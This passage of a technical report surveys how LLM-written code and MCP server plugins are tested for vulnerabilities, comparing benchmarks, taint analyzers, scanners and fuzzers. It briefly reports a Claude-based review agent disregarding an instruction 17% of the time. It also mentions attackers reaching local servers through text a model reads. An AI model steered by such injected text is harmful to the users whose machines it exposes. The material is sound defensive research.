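The researchers chose their tasks in different ways. CWEval's functions average about ten lines. Wu and colleagues ranked public vulnerabilities by difficulty and favored the hardest, and every SusVibes task is one that a human developer once got wrong. These scores measure how models do where mistakes are likely, so they don't estimate how much of all AI-written code is exploitable.

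Wu and colleagues found that all six models had lower functional success on the largest tasks than on single functions, but joint success rose for three models and fell for three. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in a missing part of existing code tends to reproduce the original, including its flaw, while an agent that designs a whole module chooses its own checks.

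The number of security tests per task has a large effect on how many programs are counted as exploitable, because failing one test fails the task. CWEval runs one security test per program, SusVibes an average of 3.5 and the Last Secure Code Benchmark 6.8. If a program had a 90% chance of withstanding each attack, independently of the others, it would withstand seven attacks only 48% of the time. Real attacks on one program are not independent, but the effect is visible in DualGauge. GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests in Python, but passed every security test on only 34.5% of tasks.

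A joint score also falls when the functional tests are strict. Patir and colleagues inspected 15 functional failures and found that 14 had output in the wrong form, such as an invented wrapper around the result. DualGauge's descriptions don't specify that form. Such failures lower the joint score without indicating whether the code is secure, so the conditional rate is the better guide to how far one can trust a program that works.

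Finally, CWEval and the Last Secure Code Benchmark did not mention security in the prompts for their main runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder to consider it.

### Supplying security tests or requirements in advance

To test such a reminder, Wu and colleagues reran four models with an added sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Joint success rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, but only by about one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Functional success changed little. Many of the original failures therefore happened because the prompt hadn't asked for security, but every model still failed more than half of the tasks with the reminder.

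More specific hints helped less in SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, joint success rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, joint success was 14.5%, but functional success fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent's code no longer worked on some tasks it had previously solved securely. The two experiments are not directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues used an older model and their starting prompt already included a reminder.

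A developer could instead supply written requirements. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, built an MCP server that takes a description of a coding task and returns security requirements for it, such as validating external input. On 59 DualGauge tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% with the server, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that passed every test of both kinds rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but this change was not statistically significant.

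Farinha also used BaxBench, in which models write complete web back ends that are then attacked with real exploits. Among working programs, the share with no successful exploit rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, and the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Farinha wrote the requirements being tested and so has an interest in the result, but the tests came from other researchers. The results are good evidence that requirements make code stricter, but weak evidence that they produce more programs a developer can use.

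Tests can also serve as requirements. When Liang and colleagues showed models some of the functional and security tests before the models wrote any code, the rate at which the code passed both kinds of hidden tests rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of benchmark and model. The rate rose in seven combinations and fell in two.

They also returned failed tests to the model so it could revise its program. On the same 465 starting programs, raw failure messages turned 83 joint failures into successes and three successes into failures. Short, structured messages repaired 80 and broke none. With only 31 tasks, none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant, though each repair is a real change to a particular program.

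Passing a test is weaker evidence that code works if the model saw the test before writing the code. Among programs that passed all the visible tests, 5.6% failed the hidden tests when the model had seen only the task description, compared with 18.8% when it had seen the visible tests first. A plugin developer who gives security tests to a coding agent should therefore withhold some attacks for the final check.

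Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, had models look for and repair vulnerabilities in web applications, then ran functional tests and exploits on the repaired code. Repairs were most reliable when the model worked on one file and least reliable when it worked on a whole project.

A safe default in a library can make instructions unnecessary. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 73% of working Go programs failed a test on checking digital signatures, compared with 4% of Python programs. The Python library requires the caller to name the permitted algorithm before it checks a signature, so almost every Python program named it.

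### False passes and false failures

These scores are reliable only if the tests are, and some tests give wrong results. One DualGauge task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. A security test calls the function with 10^15, which it should reject because the calculation would run almost forever. In Farinha's experiment, the program written with security requirements rejected the input at once, while the one written without them ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. The language model that judges DualGauge results marked both as passing. In two other tasks, it marked every security test as passed although the code had not run properly.

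Tests that inspect the source text are especially easy to pass by accident. Wu and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection and found that many of its security tests looked for particular words in the code, so adding a comment could make a vulnerable program pass some of them. They rewrote the tests to carry out real attacks, then pasted the official fix into each vulnerable program as comments and confirmed that the program still failed the new tests.

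*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, finds that most benchmarks still rely on static checks, so the security they report depends largely on the checker. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case in which a static analyzer found the targeted weakness in 18% of programs written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

False failures often come from functional tests that contradict good security practice. One BaxBench test uses the password `pass1`, so an application that requires passwords of at least eight characters fails it. Of the 23 programs that newly passed all their security tests in Farinha's DualGauge experiment, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these 17 failures to security requirements that the functional tests were not written to handle. Farinha made these judgments alone, after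 seeing the results.

Security tests can also reject a secure program because it differs from the official fix. On 82 tasks in *AuraForge* (2026), human-written security tests wrongly rejected 12.7% of secure solutions, compared with 3.1% for machine-generated tests. This can happen if a test requires even one fixed value that a correct solution doesn't need to reproduce.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a practical way to catch both kinds of error. For each of 145 tasks, the researchers ran their tests on the vulnerable program, the official fix, a second secure version and a version that refuses every request. A reviewer wrote the second secure version before seeing the official fix. This second version passed in 143 tasks, so the tests were probably too narrow in the other two. After the researchers strengthened the tests for six tasks, the version that refuses every request failed the functional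 tests in all 145.

### What carries over to plugins

Some tasks in these benchmarks involve the same operations as LLM plugins, though none of the benchmarks is a collection of plugins. One task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. The task is to write a function that fetches the content at a given address, which can point to a local file. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests because it would read any file on the server, including `/etc/passwd`. None of the six models confined the function to its proper folder. The official fix adds one check after resolving symbolic links, much like the containment check in `read_note`.

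Another task asks for a service that runs the operating system's `mount` command with values stored in a database. Four of the six models passed the values as a list of separate arguments, which no shell interprets. The other two inserted them into a shell command, which allowed command injection. All six versions passed the functional tests.

The next table covers the weakness classes most relevant to plugins. It pools results from all six models and all three task sizes, for 18 attempts per vulnerability. The access-control row also includes related flaws, such as forged requests from other websites.

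| Weakness | Vulnerabilities tested | Attempts that worked | Working attempts that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 12 | 91.7% | 62% |
| Path traversal | 18 | 88.0% | 74% |
| SQL injection | 8 | 81.9% | 76% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 80% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 97% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where each defense comes from. A careful programmer may pass arguments as a list out of habit. But to refuse forbidden network addresses or callers, the programmer has to know which ones are forbidden, and the task description doesn't specify them. Plugins have the same problem because a plugin's permitted files, destinations and callers depend on where it is installed.

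The evidence on request forgery is mixed, however. On CWEval, every model family improved on request forgery between its first and newest versions. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and seven vulnerabilities are too few to establish a rate for plugins.

The percentages themselves don't apply to plugins. The tasks were difficult and chosen for known vulnerabilities, which pushes the figures up, and the agents worked without the human review that some plugins receive. But each task checks for only a few weaknesses, so a program counted as secure may have others. The tests also attack the program directly, much like a call to an open remote server. They leave out the model that chooses a local plugin's arguments, and they don't measure what an attacker could do with the plugin's credentials.

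The finding that working code is weak evidence of secure code does transfer to plugins, including for the kinds of operation they perform. The regressions also matter for plugins that a coding model maintains. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they switch models, because a newer model may omit a defense that the old one included.

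## Static testing: following input through a plugin's source code

Static testing relies mainly on taint analysis, which checks whether untrusted input can flow from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink without passing through a sanitizer, code that makes it safe. Command injection, path traversal, request forgery and SQL injection all fit this pattern, but missing authorization doesn't, because the flaw is a missing check and the data may flow as intended.

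### Taint analysis, step by step

An analyzer starts by finding the tools that a server offers. Entry points are easy to find in ordinary websites, because web frameworks declare them in a few standard forms, but MCP servers vary more. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) inspected 100 servers written in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. In 54 of the Python servers, developers registered a tool by writing a line such as `@mcp.tool()` above a function. In 44 of the JavaScript and TypeScript servers, a general function received every `tools/call` request and selected the code to run.

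The analyzer then matches each tool to the function that implements it. In fetch-mcp, a server that downloads web pages, the tool list contains the name `fetch_html`, but the function that implements the tool is called `Fetcher.html` and is in another file. The only link between them is a branch in the general tool-call function, which checks whether the requested name is `fetch_html`. An analyzer that misses this branch has no basis for treating the input to `Fetcher.html` as hostile.

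Sun and colleagues also need this link after the analysis, because an ordinary alert gives only a file and a line. They find the smallest function containing that line and use it to determine which tool an attacker would have to call.

Next, the analyzer marks the handler's parameters as sources. In fetch-mcp these are the call's arguments. The tool's name arrives in the same request, but Hou and colleagues don't mark it as a source because it only selects a branch.

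The analyzer also builds a data-flow graph. Each node is a value in the program, and an edge means that one value can affect another. A few rules determine how taint, the label for untrusted data, spreads along the edges:

- After `x = y`, `x` is tainted if `y` is.
- Storing a tainted value in an object taints that part of the object, and reading it back taints the result.
- Passing a tainted argument to a function taints the matching parameter.
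- Returning a tainted value taints the variable that receives it.

Finally, the analyzer needs lists of sinks and sanitizers. Sun and colleagues' sinks include `subprocess.run` for commands, `requests.get` for web requests and `open` for files. They list separate sanitizers for each weakness, such as shell escaping for command injection and address validation for request forgery.

Write G for the data-flow graph, S for the sources, K for the sinks of one weakness class and Z for the sanitizers that work against that class. The analyzer raises an alert when:

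*G contains a path from some s in S to some k in K that avoids every member of Z.*

The alert lists the steps along the path, so a developer can follow the input through the code.

Data that a plugin downloads can be a source of untrusted input, just as its arguments can. Hou and colleagues found a server, search-solodit-mcp, that downloads public vulnerability reports from a website and passes part of the data to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Anyone who controls that data may be able to run commands on the user's machine. To find this flaw, an analyzer has to treat the website's response as untrusted.

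### Three versions of `read_note`

In the unchecked version of `read_note`, the parameter `name` flows into `join`, the result becomes `path`, and `path` reaches `open`. This flow has no sanitizer, so the analyzer correctly raises an alert.

The other two versions have the same flow but add a check before `open`. Whether the analyzer raises an alert depends on how its rule treats that check.

| Version | Opens files outside the folder? | Rule that ignores checks | Rule that trusts any path check | Rule that examines the check |
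|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path check | Yes | Correct alert | Correct alert | Correct alert |
| Prefix check | Yes | Correct alert | Missed flaw | Correct alert |
| Containment check | No, if the folder stays unchanged during the call | False alarm | Correctly silent | Correctly silent |

The last rule is the most useful, but someone has to work out what makes a path check adequate. For `read_note`, the code must resolve `../` and symbolic links before comparing paths, and the comparison must include the slash after the folder's name.

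CodeQL, GitHub's code analyzer, turns a program into a database that users can query for flaws. According to GitHub's *Module PathInjectionConfig*, CodeQL's Python rule for file paths accepts a prefix check only if the code has already normalized the path. Otherwise, `/srv/notes/../marker.txt` would pass a check for the permitted folder `/srv/notes/`, even though it leads to `/srv/marker.txt`.

The "GOOD" example in the rule's documentation, GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, is missing the same slash as the flawed version of `read_note`. It normalizes a path and checks that it starts with `/server/static/images`, which would also admit a sibling folder called `/server/static/images_private`. A CodeQL scan of the prefix-check version of `read_note` would therefore probably raise no alert.

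GitHub does have a Java rule for exactly this flaw, documented in *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. For Go, GitHub's *Module TaintedPath* lists checking that a path does not contain `..` among the accepted sanitizers, although a planted link can lead out of a folder without `..`. A clean result from one analyzer can therefore mean different things for two plugins with the same flaw in different languages.

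Flawed checks seem to be common in plugins. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen the source code of MCP servers for unsafe file handling. Of 10,304 findings, 61.6% involved a check that the model classified as bypassable, and 36.4% involved no check. A rule that treats any path check as safe would suppress most of these findings.

The proportions were very different among the 150 flaws that the researchers reproduced on running servers, where only 38 involved bypassing a check. The 150 were not a random sample, and some of the flawed-check findings concern web addresses and could not expose local files. Still, the static count probably overstates how often a flawed check, rather than a missing one, leads to a working attack.

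### Strengths of static testing

A static analyzer can examine code that no test executes. Hou and colleagues found an example in mcp-server-text-editor, whose `view` command displays a file. If the path names a directory, the handler instead inserts the path into a shell command that lists the directory's contents. A functional test that views only files never runs this branch, but taint analysis follows the path into both branches. The handler checks that the path is absolute, but this doesn't prevent command injection because an absolute path can contain shell syntax.

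The same example shows why an alert still needs confirmation. In the published code, the shell command runs only if the directory exists, so an attacker would first have to get a directory with a hostile name onto the machine, perhaps inside a project that the user downloads. The data flow is real, but the alert doesn't establish whether an attacker can meet that condition.

Static testing also needs no credentials, database or working installation, which is a considerable advantage for plugins because many are hard to start. When Huang and colleagues tried to run 7,222 open-source MCP servers, 86.3% of those in Python started, compared with 23.5% in Go and 11.9% in Rust. A static tool can also examine the servers that did not start, provided it supports their language.

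A static scan needs little preparation, so it can run automatically whenever the code changes. It can then catch cases where a developer or coding model has accidentally removed a defense, provided its rules cover that kind of removal.

Static analysis can prove that a particular kind of flaw is absent if the analysis is sound, meaning that its graph includes every data flow that could occur in any run of the program. If a sound analysis finds no unsanitized path, no input in any reachable state can produce the flow it checks for. Individual tests cannot establish this "every x in A and every s in R" claim.

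The proof holds only for the sources, sinks and sanitizers in the model. If the model wrongly treats the prefix check as a sanitizer, the analyzer can "prove" a vulnerable handler safe. Everyday scanners are rarely sound, partly because Python and JavaScript programs can choose which function to call while they run. Some MCP servers, for example, build a handler's name by appending the tool's name to `handle_`. A clean result from an everyday scanner therefore means only that its rules found nothing.

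### Why every analyzer makes mistakes

No analyzer can find every flaw in every program without raising false alarms. To see why, suppose that somebody built one that always finishes, always detects a handler that can open forbidden files, and never flags a safe handler. A developer could then write this handler, which runs the analyzer on its own source code:

```python
def contrary(name):
    if analyzer_raises_alert("contrary"):
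        raise PermissionError
    return open(name).read()
```

If the analyzer raises an alert, the handler refuses every request, so the alert is false. If it raises none, the handler opens any file the caller names, so the analyzer has missed a flaw. The perfect analyzer therefore cannot exist. The mathematician Henry Rice proved a general version in 1953, which covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

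Nobody needs to write a handler like `contrary`, and an analyzer may be right about most real programs. But whether a value can reach a sink often depends on loops, settings or outside data that the analyzer cannot fully determine, so its designer has to decide which kind of mistake to accept. A sound analyzer raises an alert whenever it cannot rule out a flaw, while a tool for busy developers usually reports nothing in doubtful cases.

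Zha and colleagues measured this trade-off in SCAN-MCP, their own system, which combines a language model with program analysis. With its filters on, it produced 150 reports, and the researchers confirmed 124. Without the main filters, it produced 519, and they confirmed 168. The main filters had hidden 44 real flaws, but finding those meant checking 369 more reports.

False alarms often occur because an analyzer overestimates what an attacker can control. Hou and colleagues rejected 216 groups of related findings in their first review of real servers. In 122 of them, user input did not control where a request went, and in 53 the destination was fixed or came from the server's configuration. In another 21, a local check prevented the shell injection.

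### What static testing misses

An analyzer overlooks whole tools if it doesn't recognize how the server registers them. The scanner in Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) cannot correctly extract tools that a server registers in a loop. When Hou and colleagues removed the part of their analyzer, MCP-BiFlow, that recovers tools and handlers, the number of confirmed findings in their review set fell from 424 to 287.

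They also compared five analyzers on 32 publicly known flaws in MCP servers. CodeQL found 1. Semgrep, which matches code against written patterns, found 8, and the commercial scanner Snyk Code found 10. MCPScan, made for MCP servers, found 11, although it wasn't designed to detect several of the flaws. MCP-BiFlow found 30.

Hou and colleagues chose the cases and tested their own system, so its lead may not be as large elsewhere. All the programs were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. But it shows that general-purpose scanners with their usual rules can miss most known plugin flaws. CodeQL missed even the prefix-check flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server, which Semgrep and Snyk Code both found. Hou and colleagues attribute CodeQL's poor result to default queries that don't recognize MCP tools and their parameters.

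Static analyzers can also miss flaws inside libraries. The `git_add` tool in Anthropic's Git server prepares files for inclusion in a project's history. Its handler passed the file names to the GitPython library by calling `repo.index.add(files)`. The handler itself opened no files, but a function inside the library accepted paths outside the project and read the files' contents, which a later call to another tool could return. An analyzer can catch this only if it examines the library's code or has a model that describes `index.add` as an operation that reads files. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk Code all missed the flaw. The developers fixed it in January 2026 by switching to Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the project.

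Authorization is even harder to check, because the analysis depends on who is allowed to do what. A rule can flag every handler that never calls a known permission check, but it cannot determine whether the handler needs one. A handler on a remote server with many users probably does, while one on a local server that only its own user can reach may not.

Deployment settings lie outside the source code altogether. Huang and colleagues make this dependence explicit for file access. They write Reach(t) for all the file reads and writes that an attacker can cause through tool t, and B(t; d) for those permitted in a deployment d, which includes the server's version, launch settings and intended workspace. The tool is vulnerable when:

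*Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)*

In words, an attacker can cause a file operation the deployment does not permit. Source code helps an analyst estimate Reach(t), but the permitted set depends on the installation. Huang and colleagues had a language model infer the permitted set from each tool's description, settings and code, but they did not measure how often the model was right.

### Five scanners on the same 100 servers

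Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP with four other scanners on a random sample of 100 MCP servers, spread across languages and marketplaces. They tried to reproduce every report and counted a report as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

| Scanner | Method | Confirmed reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Matches code against written rules | 27 of 141 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Uses a language model to look for flaws | 70 of 191 | 37% |
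| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | Compares each tool's code with its description | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reads the repository without other analysis | 64 of 126 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Combines a language model with program analysis | 124 of 150 | 83% |

The scanners made different mistakes. Semgrep flagged dangerous operations that no input could reach or that the surrounding code made safe. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as information leaks. The model, used on its own, proposed attacks across several tools without identifying anything that connected them. Cisco's scanner checked for mismatches between code and description, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would find coding errors.

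Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP and also judged which reports to confirm, so they had an interest in the result. They applied the same criteria to every scanner, but each SCAN-MCP report includes a proposed attack and its predicted effect, which probably makes it easier to reproduce than an alert that only points to a suspicious line. However, they counted reports as unconfirmed when a missing account or service prevented the test, so some unconfirmed reports may describe real flaws.

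The small overlap between the scanners is more informative than their ranking. Among flaws in single tools, SCAN-MCP had 105 confirmed findings and AI-Infra-Guard had 70, but they shared only 27. The language model alone had 58 and shared 14 with SCAN-MCP, so even the best scanner in the comparison missed at least 44 flaws that a simpler method found.

Running both SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard would have produced 148 confirmed single-tool findings, 41% more than SCAN-MCP alone. Adding Semgrep to SCAN-MCP would have produced only five more. A second scanner is most useful when it works differently from the first, although someone has to check its false alarms. Nobody knows how many flaws the 100 servers contain, so the share each scanner found is also unknown.

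### Surveys of open-source servers

Several groups have used static analysis to estimate how many MCP servers have security problems. Their results range from about 1% to 86%.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, with 15,962 findings in 191 of 222 popular Python servers. The researchers used CodeQL and Joern, a tool that represents code as a graph, and ran a third scanner on some of the servers. More than half of the findings concerned missing or faulty authentication or authorization, the category in which a static rule has the least information about what the server needs.

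They also used a language model to draft 54 Joern queries, then refined them until they ran without errors and behaved consistently. These checks don't show that the code the queries match is vulnerable, so the 86% is the share of servers with at least one alert, not the share an attacker can exploit.

Li and Gao used Semgrep's standard rules but also checked whether an alert fell within the code of a registered tool. They flagged 833 servers across four registries, with rates from 1.2% to 4.4%. The total may count some servers more than once, since different registry entries can lead to the same code.

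To estimate their false-alarm rate, Li and Gao inspected 41 of the flagged servers by hand and upheld 37, or 90%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Zha and colleagues' 19% for Semgrep because the two measure different things. Li and Gao counted servers after discarding alerts outside tools. They upheld a case if a parameter flowed into a dangerous operation without any validation, and did not run an attack. Zha and colleagues counted individual reports and required a visible effect.

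| Survey | Servers analyzed | What the analysis looked for | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Many weakness types, including missing access checks | 86% |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,292 | Unsafe file handling, as judged by a language model | 66% |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries | Semgrep alerts inside registered tools | 1.2% to 4.4%, by registry |
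| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | Complete data flows into or out of a tool | 2.7% |

Hou and colleagues' figure fell further after manual review, when they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, or 0.6% of those analyzed. The true share is probably higher, because they applied strict criteria in order to report the flaws to developers. The surveys also cover different servers, but differences in how broad their rules are and how much proof they require must explain much of such a wide spread. Readers can learn little from a percentage of "vulnerable" plugins without knowing both the rules and the standard of proof.

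### TrendAI's sweep of 19,000 repositories

A larger sweep shows how quickly alerts can disappear under review. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI agents to examine more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories for the security company TrendAI. The number of possible vulnerabilities fell at each stage:

| Stage | Possible vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| An agent running Google's Gemini searches the code | 17,558 |
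| A second Gemini agent removes obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| People review what remains | 93 |

The drop from 15,000 to 2,287 alerts comes only from sampling, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The Claude agent kept 438 of the 2,287 sampled alerts (19%), and human reviewers upheld 93 of those 438 (21%), or about 4% of the sample. The second Gemini agent had removed few of the false alerts, which suggests that asking a model to criticize its own findings is a weak check.

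Oliveira and Fiser call the 93 alerts "genuinely exploitable", but they describe only a manual review and don't mention trying to run the attacks. This report therefore treats them as alerts that people judged plausible, which is weaker evidence than the effects Zha and colleagues reproduced. SQL injection accounted for 26% of the 93, remote execution of commands or code for 22.5%, and path traversal for 19%.

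The reviewers' assumptions about attackers also lowered the count. The reviewers set aside 56% of the 438 cases as irrelevant in context. Some were clearly harmless, such as an SQL injection that allowed database changes the tool already permitted. Others were flaws in local servers, which the reviewers dismissed because an attacker who could talk to such a server directly would already have serious access to the machine. But Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can also reach a local server through text that the model reads. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge a related danger, that an attacker could redirect the application to a malicious model that then calls the vulnerable server. Some of the dismissed cases would have counted if the reviewers had allowed for these attacks.

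They did not treat missing authentication as a vulnerability either, because most MCP servers lack it. They told the Claude agent to ignore such cases, but it did not follow the instruction 17% of the time.

From these figures, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, most likely about 770. They mistakenly multiply 19,000 repositories by 93/2,287, which is a rate per alert, and a repository can have many alerts or none. Multiplying that rate by the roughly 15,000 alerts from which they drew the sample gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of affected repositories would be smaller, since the 93 confirmed cases came from only 68 repositories. Any missed flaws would raise both numbers. Nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that the Claude agent rejected, and the first agent may have overlooked flaws entirely.

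As part of the sweep, Oliveira and Fiser also estimated how many MCP servers contain AI-written code. GitHub's records showed activity by AI bots in 8.3% of the repositories. Developers can also paste in AI-written code under their own names, so the researchers searched for traits that they associate with it, such as emoji in source files, decorative comment boxes and many error-handling blocks. Several of these traits appeared in about a fifth of the repositories, and the researchers concluded that developers had used AI to write code in at least 20%.

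Among the 68 repositories with confirmed vulnerabilities, 42.6% showed signs of AI-written code, about twice the overall estimate. This is weak evidence that such code is less secure, because people also use emoji and comment boxes, and a large project is more likely to contain both error-handling blocks and vulnerabilities. The bot records are evidence against this, with AI activity in only 3% of the vulnerable repositories, although that is just two projects.

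## Dynamic testing: running a plugin against hostile input

A dynamic test confirms a vulnerability if it produces a forbidden effect on the running plugin. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the inputs, states and effects that the test covered.

### A test run from start to finish

Suppose a developer has turned `read_note` into an MCP server, and a tester wants to know whether callers can read files outside the notes folder. The tester first starts a copy of the server in a container. The copy should match the real server's version, settings and file permissions, but use invented notes and test credentials and have no connection to production systems. The tester then plants marker files like those described earlier outside the notes folder.

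Isolation limits the damage if an attack succeeds. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested MCP tools inside sandboxes with a read-only file system and a private temporary folder. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) also logs the requests a server sends to outside services.

Many servers never get through this first step. Ananto and colleagues began with 1,404 open-source repositories that offer MCP tools. They could install the server and list its tools for 482 of them, run at least one tool call for 417, and get a successful result for only 273. The later failures came from servers that crashed or needed credentials or outside services.

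Next, the tester sends a `tools/list` request to get the server's list of tools. In older versions of the protocol, the client and server must first complete an opening handshake. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) removes this handshake and includes the protocol version and client details in each request instead. The test client has to support the server's version, or the tester may mistake a protocol error for a successful defense.

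The tester then requests `todo.txt` to confirm that the handler works, and then points `name` at each marker in turn, using a relative path, an absolute path, a planted link and different encodings of the same characters.

The schema specifies only that `name` is a string, but which attacks to run depends on what the string means. Ananto and colleagues use a language model to infer that meaning from the tool's description and select suitable checks from a library of 74, such as path checks for a file name or address checks for a URL.

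Most test inputs should satisfy the schema, or the server may reject them before they reach the handler. The tester should also send some that violate it, because the code does not always enforce a declared limit. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the official libraries that many developers use to build MCP servers. It confirmed 13 cases in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript library where the library fails to enforce a protocol rule. For example, the Python library accepted 1001 for a field that must lie between 0 and 1. Two existing test suites found none of these gaps, largely because they send valid messages. The gaps concern the protocol's own messages and are not necessarily exploitable, but a handler that relies on such a rule may receive values its developer did not expect.

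An ordinary client library may refuse to send an invalid message, so the tester needs a client that writes its own messages. Sending the calls directly also leaves out the language model, so the result depends only on the server. MCPSafetyScanner, by contrast, probes servers with AI agents.

After each call, the tester records the request, the reply and any effects, then stops the server, restores its files and starts a fresh copy with new markers. Without this reset, a login or cached file from one test could change the result of the next.

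### What each observation proves

The tester can look for a forbidden effect in several places, which differ in what a positive result proves and what a negative result fails to rule out.

| Observation | What a positive result proves | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A marker's text appears in the reply | The handler read forbidden data and disclosed it | The handler may have read the data and discarded it |
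| A planted file changes, or a new one appears | The input caused a write, with the handler's permissions | The change may have happened somewhere else, or may happen later |
| The tester's own server receives a request | Something that processed the input contacted an address the tester chose | A firewall may have blocked the request, although internal addresses are still reachable |
| The reply takes much longer than usual | The server handled this input differently | The effect may take no extra time |
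| A sensor records a call to a dangerous function | The handler tried the operation, with the recorded values | The handler may have used a function without a sensor |

A new file is a convenient sign of command injection. The tester sends an argument that would create an empty file with a random name if a shell interpreted it. If the file appears, a shell ran the command, even if the plugin replied with an error message. To detect request forgery, the tester puts a different random label in each address sent to the plugin. The label in an incoming request identifies the call that caused it, and the request's source address shows which machine sent it.

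Response time is the weakest evidence in the table, because a busy machine or a slow network can also cause a delay. The tester should repeat the hostile and ordinary requests several times in mixed order and rule out other explanations before drawing a conclusion.

Interactive testing adds the sensors. Here is a simple one for `read_note`:

```python
real_open = builtins.open

def watched_open(path, *args, **kwargs):
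    target = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not target.startswith("/srv/notes/"):
        record("outside the notes folder", target)
    return real_open(path, *args, **kwargs)

builtins.open = watched_open
```

This code replaces Python's `open` function with a version that works out where the path leads. If that is outside the notes folder, the new version records the attempt, then opens the file as usual. Ananto and colleagues use 21 similar sensors on functions that open files, start programs or make network connections. A sensor needs a list of legitimate exceptions, since a server may open its own log or settings file during a call.

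A sensor inside the program misses a file that another program opens on the handler's behalf. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) place their sensors in the operating system's kernel, where the sensors can record the file accesses and network connections of everything in the container, in any programming language. Their dynamic test flagged all nine of the deliberately vulnerable servers they tested, while their static test flagged only the two written in Python, the only language it supports.

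However, a flag in that test means only that the server showed a risky capability, such as running commands, not that hostile input misused it. Five servers with quite different problems, including outdated packages, received the same risk score. The researchers tested no harmless servers, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms.

### Fuzzing and code coverage

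A person can write a few dozen hostile inputs for each tool, while a fuzzer generates thousands automatically, usually by making small changes to earlier ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer also measures which parts of the program each input runs. It keeps inputs that reach new code and makes further changes to them, so it gradually gets deeper into the program.

Conventional fuzzers look for crashes, but a plugin that discloses a forbidden file may return normally. Ananto and colleagues therefore combined Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, with their sensors and with rules for how a tool should respond to hostile input, such as by returning an error. They fuzzed each reachable tool for 60 seconds and found 508 possible bugs. On manual review, they rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 reproducible bugs on 118 of the 273 servers.

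These bugs vary widely in severity. In the largest group, with 115 bugs, a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display, which is harmful only if the receiving program treats the text as something like web-page code. Another 58 are log injections, and path traversal, request forgery and command injection together account for 74. The reply rules add some uncertainty because a language model writes them from the tool's description, though it doesn't judge the results.

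Ananto and colleagues ran CodeQL on the same 273 servers. It raised alerts on 95, only 56 of which were among the 118 with reproducible bugs. Even on those 56 servers, the two methods may have found different flaws. This limited overlap is a good reason to use both static and dynamic testing.

Coverage is a useful measure of what a test has missed, but full coverage doesn't show that the code is safe. In the prefix-check version of `read_note`, a request for `todo.txt` and a request for the marker in the parent folder together run every line of the handler. The handler responds correctly to both, so the tests pass with 100% coverage, but the handler would still disclose the marker in the sibling folder.

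Coverage wouldn't lead a fuzzer to this flaw either, because a path into the sibling folder runs the same lines of the handler as an ordinary note. A sensor on `open` makes the flaw much easier to find, because it records the handler's attempt to open a file even if the file doesn't exist. The fuzzer then only needs to try a name in the parent folder that begins with "notes". Without the sensor, it would have to guess the marker's full path before anything unusual appeared in the reply.

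### Repeating a request under two identities

None of these methods reliably finds missing authorization, because the forbidden request may look ordinary. To check for it, the tester can send the same request under two identities. Suppose the plugin is a shopping tool, and the tester creates accounts for two customers, Ana and Ben, with a different marker in each basket.

| Request | Sent as | Correct result | Purpose |
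|---|---|---|---|
| Show Ana's basket | Ana | Ana's marker | Confirms that the tool works |
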